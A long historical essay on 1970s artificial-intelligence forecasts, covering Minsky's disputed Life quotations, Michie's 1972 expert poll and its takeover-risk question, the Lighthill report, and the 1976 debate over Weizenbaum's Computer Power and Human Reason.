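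My guess, which no document confirms, is that the odds are no better than even that Minsky offered the timetable as *Life* printed it. It is fairest to cite it as a forecast that Darrach attributed to Minsky and that Minsky disputed. Minsky certainly made the "within a generation" forecast, which was also wrong, though by a smaller margin.

### Losing control

The evidence is much stronger that Minsky said people might lose control of intelligent machines, because he had already raised the possibility in print. In the 1966 passage that Clarke quotes in Playboy, he dismisses the idea that machines would get close to human intelligence "and then stop", and he doubts that people could keep up with them forever. He leaves open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines". He thinks that either way, the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change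 what people do and hope for.

Minsky predicted that machines would surpass humans and treated displacement as a serious possibility. His remarks in *Life* go only slightly further than the signed passage. In both, he says only that people might lose control, not that they will. Both also predict that machines will improve past the human level, but only the *Life* remarks include a schedule, with machines reaching genius level a few months after average human intelligence.

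The resemblance may not show that Minsky said these words to Darrach. Clarke's article had appeared in a popular magazine less than two years before, and Darrach might well have read it, or the original, while preparing to write about AI. He could then have rewritten Minsky's published opinions in livelier words and presented them as quotations. If so, the quotations would be inaccurate as a record of a conversation but accurate about what Minsky thought, which matters more for most purposes.

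The evidence that Minsky made the argument about the off switch is weaker. The passage Clarke quotes doesn't discuss a country that depends on a computer for its economy or defense, or the Russians being three years behind. Darrach is the only source for those details. He probably got the argument from Minsky or from someone close to him, because it is more detailed than a reporter would need for dramatic effect and it fits a man whose laboratory depended on defense money.

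In the 1966 passage, Minsky asks whether we could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase stranger than anything about control in *Life*. Clarke called it ominous and complained that hardly any study of computers and society had dealt with it. Minsky may have meant only that people might be glad to let better minds run things for them. He doesn't say that they should, so he isn't advocating that machines succeed humans. But the phrase does make his reply to Darrach about brains and circuits, "And why not?", sound authentic, because he had expressed much the same indifference in print four years earlier.

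### The pets

No signed statement by Minsky from these years is known to contain the joke about pets, and McCorduck credits it to Fredkin instead. She writes in her memoir that Fredkin said, more than forty years earlier, that mature AIs would find humans dull and "maybe they'd keep us as pets". She knew both men, and in the 1970s she was interviewing researchers for her history of the field.

The two attributions are compatible. Fredkin and Minsky were colleagues at MIT, so either may have picked up the line from the other, or Fredkin may have read it in *Life*. Darrach may also have heard it from somebody else at Project MAC, where he spoke to several people he doesn't name, and attributed it to Minsky, the most famous man there.

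*American Heritage* has a third version, in which Minsky says that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". The magazine dates this to around 1967 and gives no source. If it is genuine, Minsky told the joke more than once and changed it to suit the occasion, which would make the *Life* quotation more believable. It could just as easily be a later distortion of the line in *Life*. In the *Life* version, humans are lucky if they are kept as pets, while the *American Heritage* version rules out even that and is the only one of the two to give a timeframe.

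Minsky probably did say something like it to Darrach. The remark suits his manner and follows from a worry he certainly had. But it is a joke about how little say people would have if they lost control, and should not be counted as a separate prediction. Darrach may have taken it seriously, since he had also looked for a sign that an SRI scientist was joking and found none.

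## What other AI researchers expected, 1972 to 1974

A 1972 poll is better evidence of what most AI researchers around 1970 thought than the *Life* article, which writers often cite to show that researchers expected human-level machines within a few years. The poll's respondents expected such machines far later than Minsky's reported "three to eight years", but about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over saw a serious risk.

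### Michie's poll

Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* on February 23, 1973. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, describes the respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. Michie showed the answers in a graph. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, gives the percentages:

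- 27 percent expected it in 20 years or less, which means by 1992.
- 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, between 1992 and 2022.
- 42 percent expected it to take more than 50 years.

Grace counts 63 respondents in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), so four of the 67 probably skipped this question. On that count, the three groups contain roughly 17, 20 and 26 people. The middle respondent falls in the second group, and Grace puts the median at 50 years.

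That median may be too high. Grace thinks respondents had only five answers to choose from, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that none of them seems to have fallen between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected to wait 35 years would have had to choose 20 or 50, so the true median could be almost anywhere between 1992 and 2022.

Here are the poll and the earlier forecasts in order of date:

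| Forecast | Year made | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 |
| Darrach's other researchers ("give us 15 years") | 1970 | 1985 |
| First group in Michie's poll (27 percent) | 1972 | by 1992 |
| Minsky's textbook ("within a generation") | 1967 | about 1992 to 1997 |
| Second group in Michie's poll (32 percent) | 1972 | 1992 to 2022 |
| Third group in Michie's poll (42 percent) | 1972 | after 2022 |

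The *Life* forecast was far earlier than the normal range of predictions. Its latest date, 1978, was only six years after the poll. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so few of them, if any, could have expected a human-level machine by then. Even the 15 years estimated by Darrach's other researchers is shorter than nearly every answer in the poll.

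Minsky's textbook forecast is much less unusual. It falls near the border between the first and second groups, so he would have been on the optimistic side of the field, but many other researchers had similar expectations. Good's forecasts had also moved later. He once guessed 1978 for his whole scenario, but Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

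### Why the dates were so distant

Michie's article suggests why people who knew the field gave such distant dates. He listed seven things that even a primitive working model of an intelligent system should be able to do, including forming its own picture of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan goes wrong, and drawing general lessons from past successes and failures. Between them, experimental programs could already do all seven, and Michie thought complete but primitive models were "not very far off". He treated how long it would then take to bring them near human performance as a separate question.

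Researchers understood the last of these abilities least. Michie called it inductive generalization and considered it central to intelligence. The self-educating machine in *Life* would have needed it most.

Michie also thought people misjudged which tasks were hard. The software that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back could rely on simple equations because its world was simple and predictable. A trip to the tobacconist and back was much harder, since somebody might have blocked the stairs or locked the front door. Michie wrote that every human being is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, but has practiced for so long that the skill seems easy.

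The robots of the day support his view. One at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, without vision, using mechanical feedback. Minsky had predicted a machine that could grease a car and read Shakespeare. Darrach had imagined Shakey exploring the moon, but according to Michie, people planning a similar vehicle for Mars thought they would first need a ten-year research program on machine intelligence.

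### How much weight can the poll bear?

Michie doesn't say how the 67 people were chosen or how many others declined to answer. AI Impacts notes that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Even if the 63 answers were a random sample of the field, each percentage could be wrong by about 10 points in either direction, and an unrepresentative sample could be further off. For example, people working "close to" the field may have been more skeptical than those in it, and the results don't separate the two groups.

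The milestone, "adult human level", is also vague. It could mean matching an adult at everything, including everyday errands, or only at the intellectual work that most of the respondents studied. Two respondents who expected the same future could therefore have given dates decades apart.

Nobody seems to have asked the respondents to Michie's poll how confident they were, and for some researchers the degree of confidence mattered more than the date. Muehlhauser quotes McCarthy as saying in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. No single answer in the poll could have expressed so wide a range.

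Still, these problems could not plausibly make 1978 a typical answer. The poll is also a better guide to ordinary opinion than a collection of famous quotations because, as Grace points out, people who volunteer forecasts in public tend to be more optimistic. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop, and that for the time being one could only sample subjective opinion.

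### The risk of a takeover

The poll also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to Michie, about half of those who replied considered it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". He reports these results only in words and doesn't say how many people replied.

About half of those who answered thought there was at least a substantial risk of displacement, in the sense of humans losing control. Minsky's remarks about control in *Life* therefore look much more ordinary than his timetable. Those who saw a substantial risk did not necessarily expect humans to lose control, but Minsky too said only that people might.

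The word "ultimate" set no time limit, so a person who thought human-level machines were a century away could still call the risk substantial. A person who called it "negligible" might have meant that machines would never be capable enough, that people would keep them under control, or that the problem was too remote to think about. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed something like the last view in 1963. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that machines taking over was a bridge a long way in the future, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

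Most respondents also thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. A person can expect great benefits from a technology and still think people might lose control of it. Michie mentions no question about succession, so the poll doesn't show whether any respondents thought a takeover would be good.

### The meeting at Lake Como

Michie, McCarthy and eight other men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from June 11 to 15, 1972, under the auspices of the Rockefeller Foundation. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a history that draws on archival records of the conference, describes their purpose as addressing threats to humanity that might arise from machine intelligence. Most of the men were computer scientists from universities and companies such as IBM and Xerox, and one, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, came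 from the Bank of Scotland.

In Michie's less dramatic summary in *Nature*, the group expected engineers to connect the computers that ran a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police and banks. AI research for other purposes, such as space exploration, would probably later give these networks the ability to plan and make decisions. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control.

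*Life* had made a similar argument about dependence, but its version also involved the Russians and a machine of incalculable powers. A researcher could have answered "more than 50 years" in Michie's poll and still worried that a city in 1990 would be unable to switch off its computers.

The group suggested auditing computer programs, writing programs that would help people understand other programs, and eventually having programs teach people how to use intelligent systems. Auditing is sensible, but a program that explains other programs helps only if people can trust it, and it might itself become too complicated to check. Michie described this as an early stage of a study that would take several years.

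### The survey by Firschein and his colleagues

A second survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), appeared later that year at the third international conference on AI. Unlike Michie, Firschein and colleagues divided AI into areas and thought up products that progress in each might lead to. They asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They also asked whether the products' applications and social consequences were possible, and whether they were desirable.

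They used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had invented for long-term forecasting. The organizers question each expert separately, show the panel a summary of the answers, and let the experts revise their own. This stops the most famous panelist from dominating the discussion. It also tends to pull answers toward the middle, so the experts may appear to agree more than they really did.

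Asking about products is less vague than Michie's question, because it is easier to tell whether a company sells a particular kind of machine than whether a computer has reached adult human level. Separate dates for prototypes and commercial products also help, because a laboratory demonstration can come many years before a machine that works reliably elsewhere. Darrach had blurred the distinction between the two when he wrote about Shakey.

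The panel could react only to products the organizers had imagined. "Prototype" is a loose term, since a machine that worked once under ideal conditions might count. The experts were also judging the prospects and social value of their own work, an interest that even a large panel would have shared.

In 1973, the earliest year in Minsky's reported forecast, Firschein and three colleagues wrote that, in their own opinion, machines were "still remote" from anything comparable in complexity to human thought. Two of the four, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked at the institute that had built Shakey.

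Their paper also includes a table of dates for human-level machines. AI Impacts thinks the table shows the results of Michie's poll, and Muehlhauser uses it as a source for those results. Grace found that one collection of forecasts had apparently listed the same poll twice, once under Michie's name and once under Firschein and Coles. The two papers should therefore not count as independent evidence about when researchers expected human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on that question until 2005.

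### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council had meanwhile asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by four other scientists, including Michie.

Lighthill sorted the work into three kinds. He thought industrial automation and computer models of the brain were worth supporting for their own sake. The third kind, which included building general-purpose robots, was meant to connect the other two, and he judged it a disappointment. One of his main reasons was the *combinatorial explosion*. The number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that a method which works on a small example can be useless on a real one.

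Michie agreed about the difficulty and called the combinatorial explosion the natural enemy of everyone in the field. But he thought knowledge could overcome it, and his best example was Dendral, Stanford's chemistry program. One compound had 11,428,365 possible molecular structures. Dendral used its stored chemical theory and a mass spectrum to cut these to 22,366, and one further kind of measurement left a single structure. This doesn't fully answer Lighthill, because Dendral relied on knowledge of chemistry, and a general-purpose machine would need similar knowledge of almost every subject.

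Lighthill's classification also left little room for studying intelligence for its own sake. Michie defined the scientific goal of AI as a theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found", in machines or animals. If that goal is worthwhile, research can be valuable even if it helps neither factories nor brain scientists.

According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. British researchers had good reason to avoid promises they might not be able to keep. Michie's article cites the report as forthcoming, so he knew about it when he presented his colleagues as fairly cautious. That gave him a motive to emphasize the poll, though it is no reason to think he misreported it.

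The effect in the United States is harder to isolate because Congress had separately pushed the Defense Department toward research with a clear military purpose, and American researchers were finding out for themselves how hard the problems were. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered a time of "explosive growth" when he wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

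Muehlhauser finds that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. One collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, and two of them are Moravec's. The collection is incomplete, so the drop may partly reflect which forecasts its compilers found. A shortage of money did not always make researchers more careful. Patrick Winston of MIT recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

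## Weizenbaum's attack of 1976 and the replies

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published early in 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that the field's exaggerations were a moral problem as well as a scientific one, and he attacked a number of colleagues. Within weeks they were arguing about the book over the network that linked their computers. Many of the messages survive, and they show AI researchers discussing one another's public claims directly rather than through journalists.

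Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin that had fled the Nazis, as the historian Philipp Sarasin recounts in *Schlecht gealtert* (2022), a critical rereading of the book. According to a review by the Stanford geneticist Lederberg (1976), Weizenbaum wrote the book because people had responded to ELIZA, his program that imitated a psychotherapist, as if it were a sympathetic companion.

### The argument of the book

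Weizenbaum's case against giving certain tasks to computers does not depend on computers being stupid. In outline, with page numbers from the first edition, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can set a limit to machine intelligence in principle. Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" that a computer could attain (p. 210).
2. Intelligence depends on a history of living in the world, and a computer's history must differ from a human being's.
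3. So however intelligent a computer becomes, its intelligence will always be alien to ours in a certain range of human affairs (p. 213).
4. Treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes them (p. 266).
5. People should therefore keep some tasks away from computers, even tasks that a computer could perform.

Weizenbaum (1976) restated the first three steps in *A Response to John McCarthy* because he thought McCarthy had misread them. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) picked out step 4 as the assumption behind the whole book.

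Weizenbaum's argument is compatible with machines surpassing humans at most, but not all, intellectual work. He worried that people would choose to let machines displace humans by handing over work that ought to stay with a person. This would not require a machine to want control or to seize it.

Many readers missed the first step. McCarthy listed among the book's main points that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Lederberg wrote that Weizenbaum had prophesied that machines would never emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree. Sarasin reads him similarly, but notices that he also says people cannot *want* such a machine, which would be odd to add if such a machine were impossible.

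Weizenbaum was partly to blame for this. Sarasin quotes a passage about hearing "with the third ear" and sensing a living truth beyond any standard of proof, a kind of understanding that Weizenbaum said a computer could not simulate. A reader who remembers that passage but forgets page 210 will think that he set a limit on intelligence. The two passages are consistent only if human understanding is something other than a high degree of intelligence, which is what Weizenbaum meant by "alien".

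The move from step 3 to step 5 is harder to defend. An alien intelligence might still do a job well, so the conclusion depends on step 4, which Buchanan found difficult to apply. He pointed out that people sometimes want to be treated anonymously, as when they vote. A computer that counts ballots ignores nearly everything about the voters, and nobody feels less human for it. Weizenbaum's conclusion is much more plausible for work in which understanding the other person is part of the job, such as psychotherapy, the case he argued most fully.

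### Why false claims could do harm

Weizenbaum thought claims that computers would soon fully understand people could do harm even if they were false, because people would act on them long before anyone disproved them.

Weizenbaum's main evidence was ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a person's statements back into questions. According to Sarasin, Weizenbaum described people who believed the program understood them and who asked him to leave the room because the conversation had become too personal. He concluded that even a very short encounter with a fairly simple program could give ordinary people serious delusions.

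Sarasin objects that Weizenbaum offered no proof of this, and that some of ELIZA's authority came from Weizenbaum himself. Weizenbaum had written that people trusted the program partly because a university professor had built it. Sarasin thinks Weizenbaum's surprise was a little put on, and the objection is fair on that point, but it also supports Weizenbaum's argument. If a professor's prestige could make people overrate a program that he openly called a parody, people would presumably overrate machines even more when professors announced that they could think.

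Simon and Newell had made such an announcement in 1958, and Weizenbaum chose it when he wanted a single example of the field's boasting. Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum's book bludgeoned colleagues with "selected quotations from writings of 20 years ago", and in his own account of the field's early prophecies he borrowed Simon and Newell's phrase "visible future".

Programs are often so complex that nobody understands the basis for their decisions. The second harm Weizenbaum warned of, in Buchanan's summary, is that managers, physicians and others then stop feeling responsible for the results. This can happen even with a mediocre program if the people in charge believe its decisions are better than their own. A false forecast that machines will surpass humans can therefore cause some of the loss of control it predicts.

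The last harm was to people's idea of reasoning. Weizenbaum took the phrase "instrumental reason" from the philosopher Max Horkheimer and used it for reasoning that deals only with the means to a given end. In one of his stories, as summarized in a lecture on the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* page, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think it enough to say that the bombing was wrong, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. He feared that computing encouraged people to treat every question this way, as a technical problem.

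### The anonymous memo

Weizenbaum also quoted an internal memorandum without naming its author (note 9, page 286). McCarthy evidently pressed him for the name, because Weizenbaum replied that the person had let him quote the memo on condition of anonymity, and that it was "not nice" of McCarthy to press him to break his word.

The copy of this reply in McCarthy's files, dated April 16, 1976, ends with a short message to Edward Fredkin. In it McCarthy passes on Weizenbaum's explanation for quoting "your memo without attribution". He says he remembers Fredkin telling him instead that Weizenbaum had simply announced he would quote the memo anonymously, and he asks for Fredkin's recollection.

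This is strong evidence that Fredkin wrote the memo. McCarthy takes the authorship for granted, recalls hearing about the matter from Fredkin, and asks only about the terms of the permission. Fredkin also worked at MIT with Weizenbaum, who could easily have seen an internal paper of his. But the attribution relies on McCarthy's word alone. Weizenbaum did not confirm it in his reply, and the file contains no answer from Fredkin, so it is best to say that McCarthy identified Fredkin as the author.

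Whichever account of the permission is right, Fredkin did not write the memo for the public, and it was Weizenbaum who brought it to lay readers. It therefore shows what people in the field said to each other, which may differ from what they chose to announce. Fredkin's view of AI as the next stage of evolution is better documented in what he told McCorduck under his own name.

### An argument by computer

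McCarthy (1976) titled his review *An Unreasonable Book*. In a draft of March 17, 1976, he wrote that Weizenbaum was using computer science to support three critics of technology, Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Theodore Roszak, who condemned the scientific world view on moral grounds. He thought the book, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. He also complained that Weizenbaum kept making extreme statements and later contradicting them.

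Two days later McCarthy had heard from Lederberg, who sent a review of his own, and from Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory, who praised McCarthy's. But Kuipers (1976) believed that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured some important concerns, which he tried to restate calmly in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*.

Weizenbaum answered McCarthy in April. He said his main point, if there was only one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether that way is science, religion, a political dogma or the computer metaphor. Science could not lead people to a "wrong" view of life, in his opinion, but any system of thought would give them an impoverished one if they took it to be the only legitimate view. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, responded two days later. Several of the smaller charges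 went like this:

| McCarthy's charge | Weizenbaum's answer | McCarthy's rejoinder |
|---|---|---|
| The book owes its style and politics to the New Left. | This is smear by association, like calling someone a "commie". | The point is not central, and he will drop the sentence unless he can put it more clearly. |
| The book is part of a struggle over appointments at MIT. | The charge is absurd and indecent. | He should reword it, but MIT's linguists do dismiss computer linguists arrogantly. |
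| Weizenbaum denies that science is the main source of knowledge. | People know who their parents are without science. | True. Science is the main reliable source of *general* knowledge. |
| He would give up on any problem that AI had not solved in 20 years. | He wrote that present ignorance alone cannot prove something impossible for computers (p. 198). | He did write things that counter his own criticism, and this inconsistency is a major fault. |
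| His remark that people who know who they are need not ask what to do (p. 273) invites a priesthood. | The remark means that nobody needs moral experts. | He did not intend a priesthood, but vague sayings attract would-be priests. |

McCarthy conceded at least something on each of these. He said that trading polemics drew attention to verbal slips and away from the positions each side had stated well, and he challenged Weizenbaum to an oral debate at MIT on the larger issues. One question he proposed was whether it is impossible for a computer to understand humans.

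The reviews then took months to reach print. Lederberg had written his for the *New York Times*, which accepted it but had not published it when he prepared a later version. By September Buchanan was assembling a Stanford memo with all three Stanford reviews. On September 22 Weizenbaum told Buchanan that Buchanan's review was not offensive and was deep enough to deserve a careful answer, but that he would not have time to write one. He added that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his own review, or to "correct" it, as Weizenbaum would put it. The same day, Lederberg messaged Buchanan to suggest a line saying that people had already discussed the reviews widely over the networks.

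### Could a computer understand people?

McCarthy disputed the claim that machine intelligence must stay alien. He wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, although their experience is very different.

The example shows that a mind can build a rich picture of the world from very limited information, which matters for machines with poor vision and hearing. But people who are deaf and blind have human bodies, get hungry, grow up in families, know that they will die, and learn from people who share these experiences. Weizenbaum's objection was to the machine's whole history, so the example would be a better reply if he had objected only to its senses.

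Kuipers accepted that even an intelligent computer would be separated from humans by an "enormous cultural gulf". He compared this with social scientists' view that professionals such as psychiatrists and judges need to share some culture with the people they deal with. He concluded that using a computer in these roles would be inappropriate "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment".

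Weizenbaum wanted an objection that would still hold if a machine turned out to be a good judge. Such a machine would refute a technical objection.

Lederberg found a slightly different version of this part of the book persuasive. In his version, the knowledge behind human compassion and judgment comes from a lifetime of having been human or, "in a word, of having shared love", and he thought it unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer machines that privilege. He otherwise criticized Weizenbaum's arguments as mostly repeated assertions of personal faith, and he warned against declaring the human brain incomprehensible. He wrote that biologists had lost years because some of them believed chemistry could never explain how a cell reproduces, but the structure of DNA then proved remarkably simple.

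Ten years later, McCarthy gave a better reply than the deaf-blind example. *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986) placed no limit on how much a program could eventually learn about people by scientific experiment. A program might come to know more about humans than humans know, just as people, without living as dogs or apes, have learned more about those animals than the animals know about themselves.

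This is a good answer if understanding people means explaining and predicting what they do, but a weaker one if it means knowing what a loss or a humiliation is like for the person who suffers it. A veterinarian can know a great deal about dogs without knowing what it is like to be one. Weizenbaum would still have to explain why a judge or a therapist needs this second kind of knowledge. McCarthy called his confidence in eventual success "just an opinion" and did not consider the problem ripe for attack.

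On some points the two hardly understood each other. Weizenbaum wrote that his whole book was an attack on "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", presumably meaning the habit of valuing reasoning for the control it gives. McCarthy said he did not understand the phrase and asked him to explain it.

### Machines as psychotherapists

According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy saw no objection to computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses by it. He wrote that a surgeon has to see a patient as an object for a while in order to cut, but that nobody should ever lead the patient to see himself that way. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as objects, and that this picture of human beings would do too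 much harm to the whole culture.

McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This wording narrows his disagreement with Weizenbaum. If "cure" means leaving the person whole, then a program that damaged its patients' view of themselves would not have cured them, and McCarthy could object to it too. He also knew of no program that he would support and thought such work premature, so he and Weizenbaum would have agreed about every computer therapist that existed in 1976.

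Weizenbaum and Lederberg disagreed about whether evidence could ever settle the question of computer therapy. In the later version of his review, Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users had been confused, or whether many found it useful while knowing full well that they were talking to themselves. He also asked whether experiments could show that such programs helped, and at a reasonable cost. He was skeptical but would not rule it out, because patients do most of the work in therapy themselves and might benefit from a machine as they might from a book.

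Lederberg's questions are the right ones to ask about patients. They are less useful against Weizenbaum's worry about the culture, because every patient could feel better while people in general came to expect less of one another. Weizenbaum did not claim to have proved this belief, but he thought opponents should at least consider it.

McCarthy also worried about what would happen to the researchers. Weizenbaum had called some projects, including computer psychotherapy, obscene. McCarthy argued that if people saw the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's work that way, they would start looking for ways to stop it, and he believed that activists were already seeking the power to approve or forbid research. He asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

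### Saying no without giving reasons

Buchanan made the most damaging criticism. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop research on recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. He thought the duty to exempt life from "the madness of treating everything as an object" was reason enough, and that nobody should even need to state it (p. 260). He urged scientists to find the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong (p. 276).

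Buchanan replied that it is just as mad to assume that one's own decisions about research need no justification. He argued that the public and its legislators cannot make informed choices if scientists won't explain themselves. Hearing that someone has consulted his conscience is not much comfort, he added, since nobody else knows what it tells him.

This is a serious problem for Weizenbaum, because people who follow their conscience are not always cautious. A researcher who sincerely sided with the machines, as Darrach believed Ross Quillian did, could follow his conscience and start building humanity's successors. Weizenbaum would have to give reasons to dissuade him. He had reasons to give, including his account of the surgeon and the patient, so his refusal to explain was unnecessary.

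Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to renounce projects whose side effects are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Buchanan thought this would rule out almost anything interesting in energy, communication or transportation. Lederberg did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous, and pointed out that people could still argue about Gutenberg's printing press.

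Speech recognition was the hardest test, because the military was funding research on it. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that the Defense Department paid for this work to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied it. He had written that the Department saw the project as a step toward a fully automated battlefield and that, in his own opinion, governments would use the results for snooping. To support that opinion, he cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the country.

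Lederberg agreed that the danger was real, but said the same machines might free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. In 1980 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, whom Sarasin quotes, objected that the dangers came from the world's power structures, and that appealing to scientists' consciences distracted people from them. Lem has a point, since a government refused by one laboratory can usually find another. But it still needs someone to do the work, and Weizenbaum was writing for the people it would ask.

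The reviewers were closer to Weizenbaum on who should be in charge. Kuipers wrote that a human must be responsible for anything a machine does until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. Buchanan wanted programs that could explain their reasoning, and managers who were able and willing to overrule them. He quoted Wiener's advice to give people and computers each what is properly theirs, which he thought more constructive than anything in Weizenbaum's book. Lederberg expected programs to grow into something their authors had never written in detail, and said people should trust them only after testing them by experience.

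### Had researchers spoken irresponsibly?

McCarthy summed up another of the book's points as "certain people and institutions are bad". Weizenbaum replied that he would call very few people bad, and gave Hitler and Himmler as examples. But he thought some of the colleagues McCarthy had listed were often wrong and sometimes behaved irresponsibly, especially when speaking or writing for lay audiences. He added that there appeared to be "wide agreement" on this within the AI community. He objected to the effect of such talk on the public, whatever the speaker's motive.

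Weizenbaum named nobody who agreed with him, but some of his critics came close to agreeing. Buchanan thought researchers' claims upset Weizenbaum more than their research did, but conceded that the claims should perhaps have been more cautious. Researchers might have said, for example, that computers would simulate *some* aspects of human thought and would complement human problem solvers rather than replace them. Lederberg more bluntly called the old prophecies about translation, chess, management and military command "simply wrong", and wrote that the wiser people in the field should have learned not to make forecasts when they had new tools but no real insight into the tasks.

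Buchanan, however, dated the claims to ten and twenty years earlier, and Lederberg wrote of the early 1950s and of "the zealots of 20 years ago". These dates suggest that the field had since matured. Weizenbaum disliked that suggestion and wrote to Lederberg privately on April 19, 1976. He said he was stunned by Lederberg's response to him, promised to make a change that Lederberg had requested, and asked whether Lederberg would really not change or remove his "20 year" statements. The later version still contains them.

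In March, Lederberg had written that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices that may result" from neglecting moral responsibility, a sentence that must have been painful for a man with Weizenbaum's history. He later replaced it with a warning that people who leave moral decisions to machines, or to superhuman abstractions, could "once again ignite the holocaust". He told Buchanan that he had changed only one sentence, after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended meaning, but the later version also has a new paragraph on psychotherapy.

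Weizenbaum had the stronger argument about dates. The *Life* article, which reported Minsky's forecast and Lederberg's own hopes for programs that write programs, was less than six years old. Even if Darrach exaggerated both, the public had been hearing such forecasts well after the 1950s, from some of the same people.

McCarthy did not address the claim of wide agreement in his rejoinder. In 1986 he granted that some people thought the field was further along than it was, and might mislead others about what the next year's programs could do. He called this unfortunate, like all exaggeration, but no more tragic than exaggerated hopes that a disease is about to be cured, and perhaps less so. Anyone who did trust a program too much, he argued, would be rudely corrected by experience.

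That is true of a program that gives visibly wrong answers, but one that merely changes what people expect of a doctor or a friend could go uncorrected indefinitely. Weizenbaum was most concerned about this kind of harm.

These messages give his claim modest support. Two of his reviewers agreed that researchers had promised too much, but neither accused anyone of doing so recently or used the word "irresponsible".

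### The quarrel over *The Fifth Generation*

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, about a ten-year Japanese project to build machines that would reason, make judgments and understand speech. They wanted the United States to respond with a program on the scale of the moon landing. The New York Review of Books printed Weizenbaum's review on October 27.

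Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that soon nobody could plausibly claim to be an intellectual without depending intimately on the computer, and that those who held out would be stranded in "a quaint museum of the intellect". In his opening quiz, Weizenbaum replaces the computer with "XXX" and suggests that Goebbels could have spoken the sentence at the Berlin book burning.

Weizenbaum then quotes Simon and Newell's 1958 claim and says that their ambition "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". This can be reconciled with page 210, because Simon and Newell had predicted that machines would cover the whole range of human problems, and Weizenbaum had always excluded part of that range. But "absurd" is a much stronger word than "alien", and someone who read only the review would not guess that he had set no bound on machine intelligence.

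Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that the burden of producing the world's future knowledge would pass "from human heads to machine artifacts". They presented this displacement of humans from a central role as good news. Weizenbaum replied that computers do not even produce information. He said they transform it and usually lose some, since nobody can tell from the number 7 that a computer got it by adding 2 and 5. He is right about addition, but this doesn't show that computers can't produce knowledge. A new theorem is already implicit in the axioms, yet mathematicians learn something when a person or a machine proves it.

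Weizenbaum is more convincing on what people might give up. The head of the Japanese project had promised that the new computers would take over physical labor and eliminate "distortions in values". Weizenbaum thought this depended less on the machines than on whether people would give up the right to determine their own values for convenience. He pointed to the parents who already left that job to the television set. He also asked how society would provide for people who lost their work to machines, when their right to feed their families depended largely on working.

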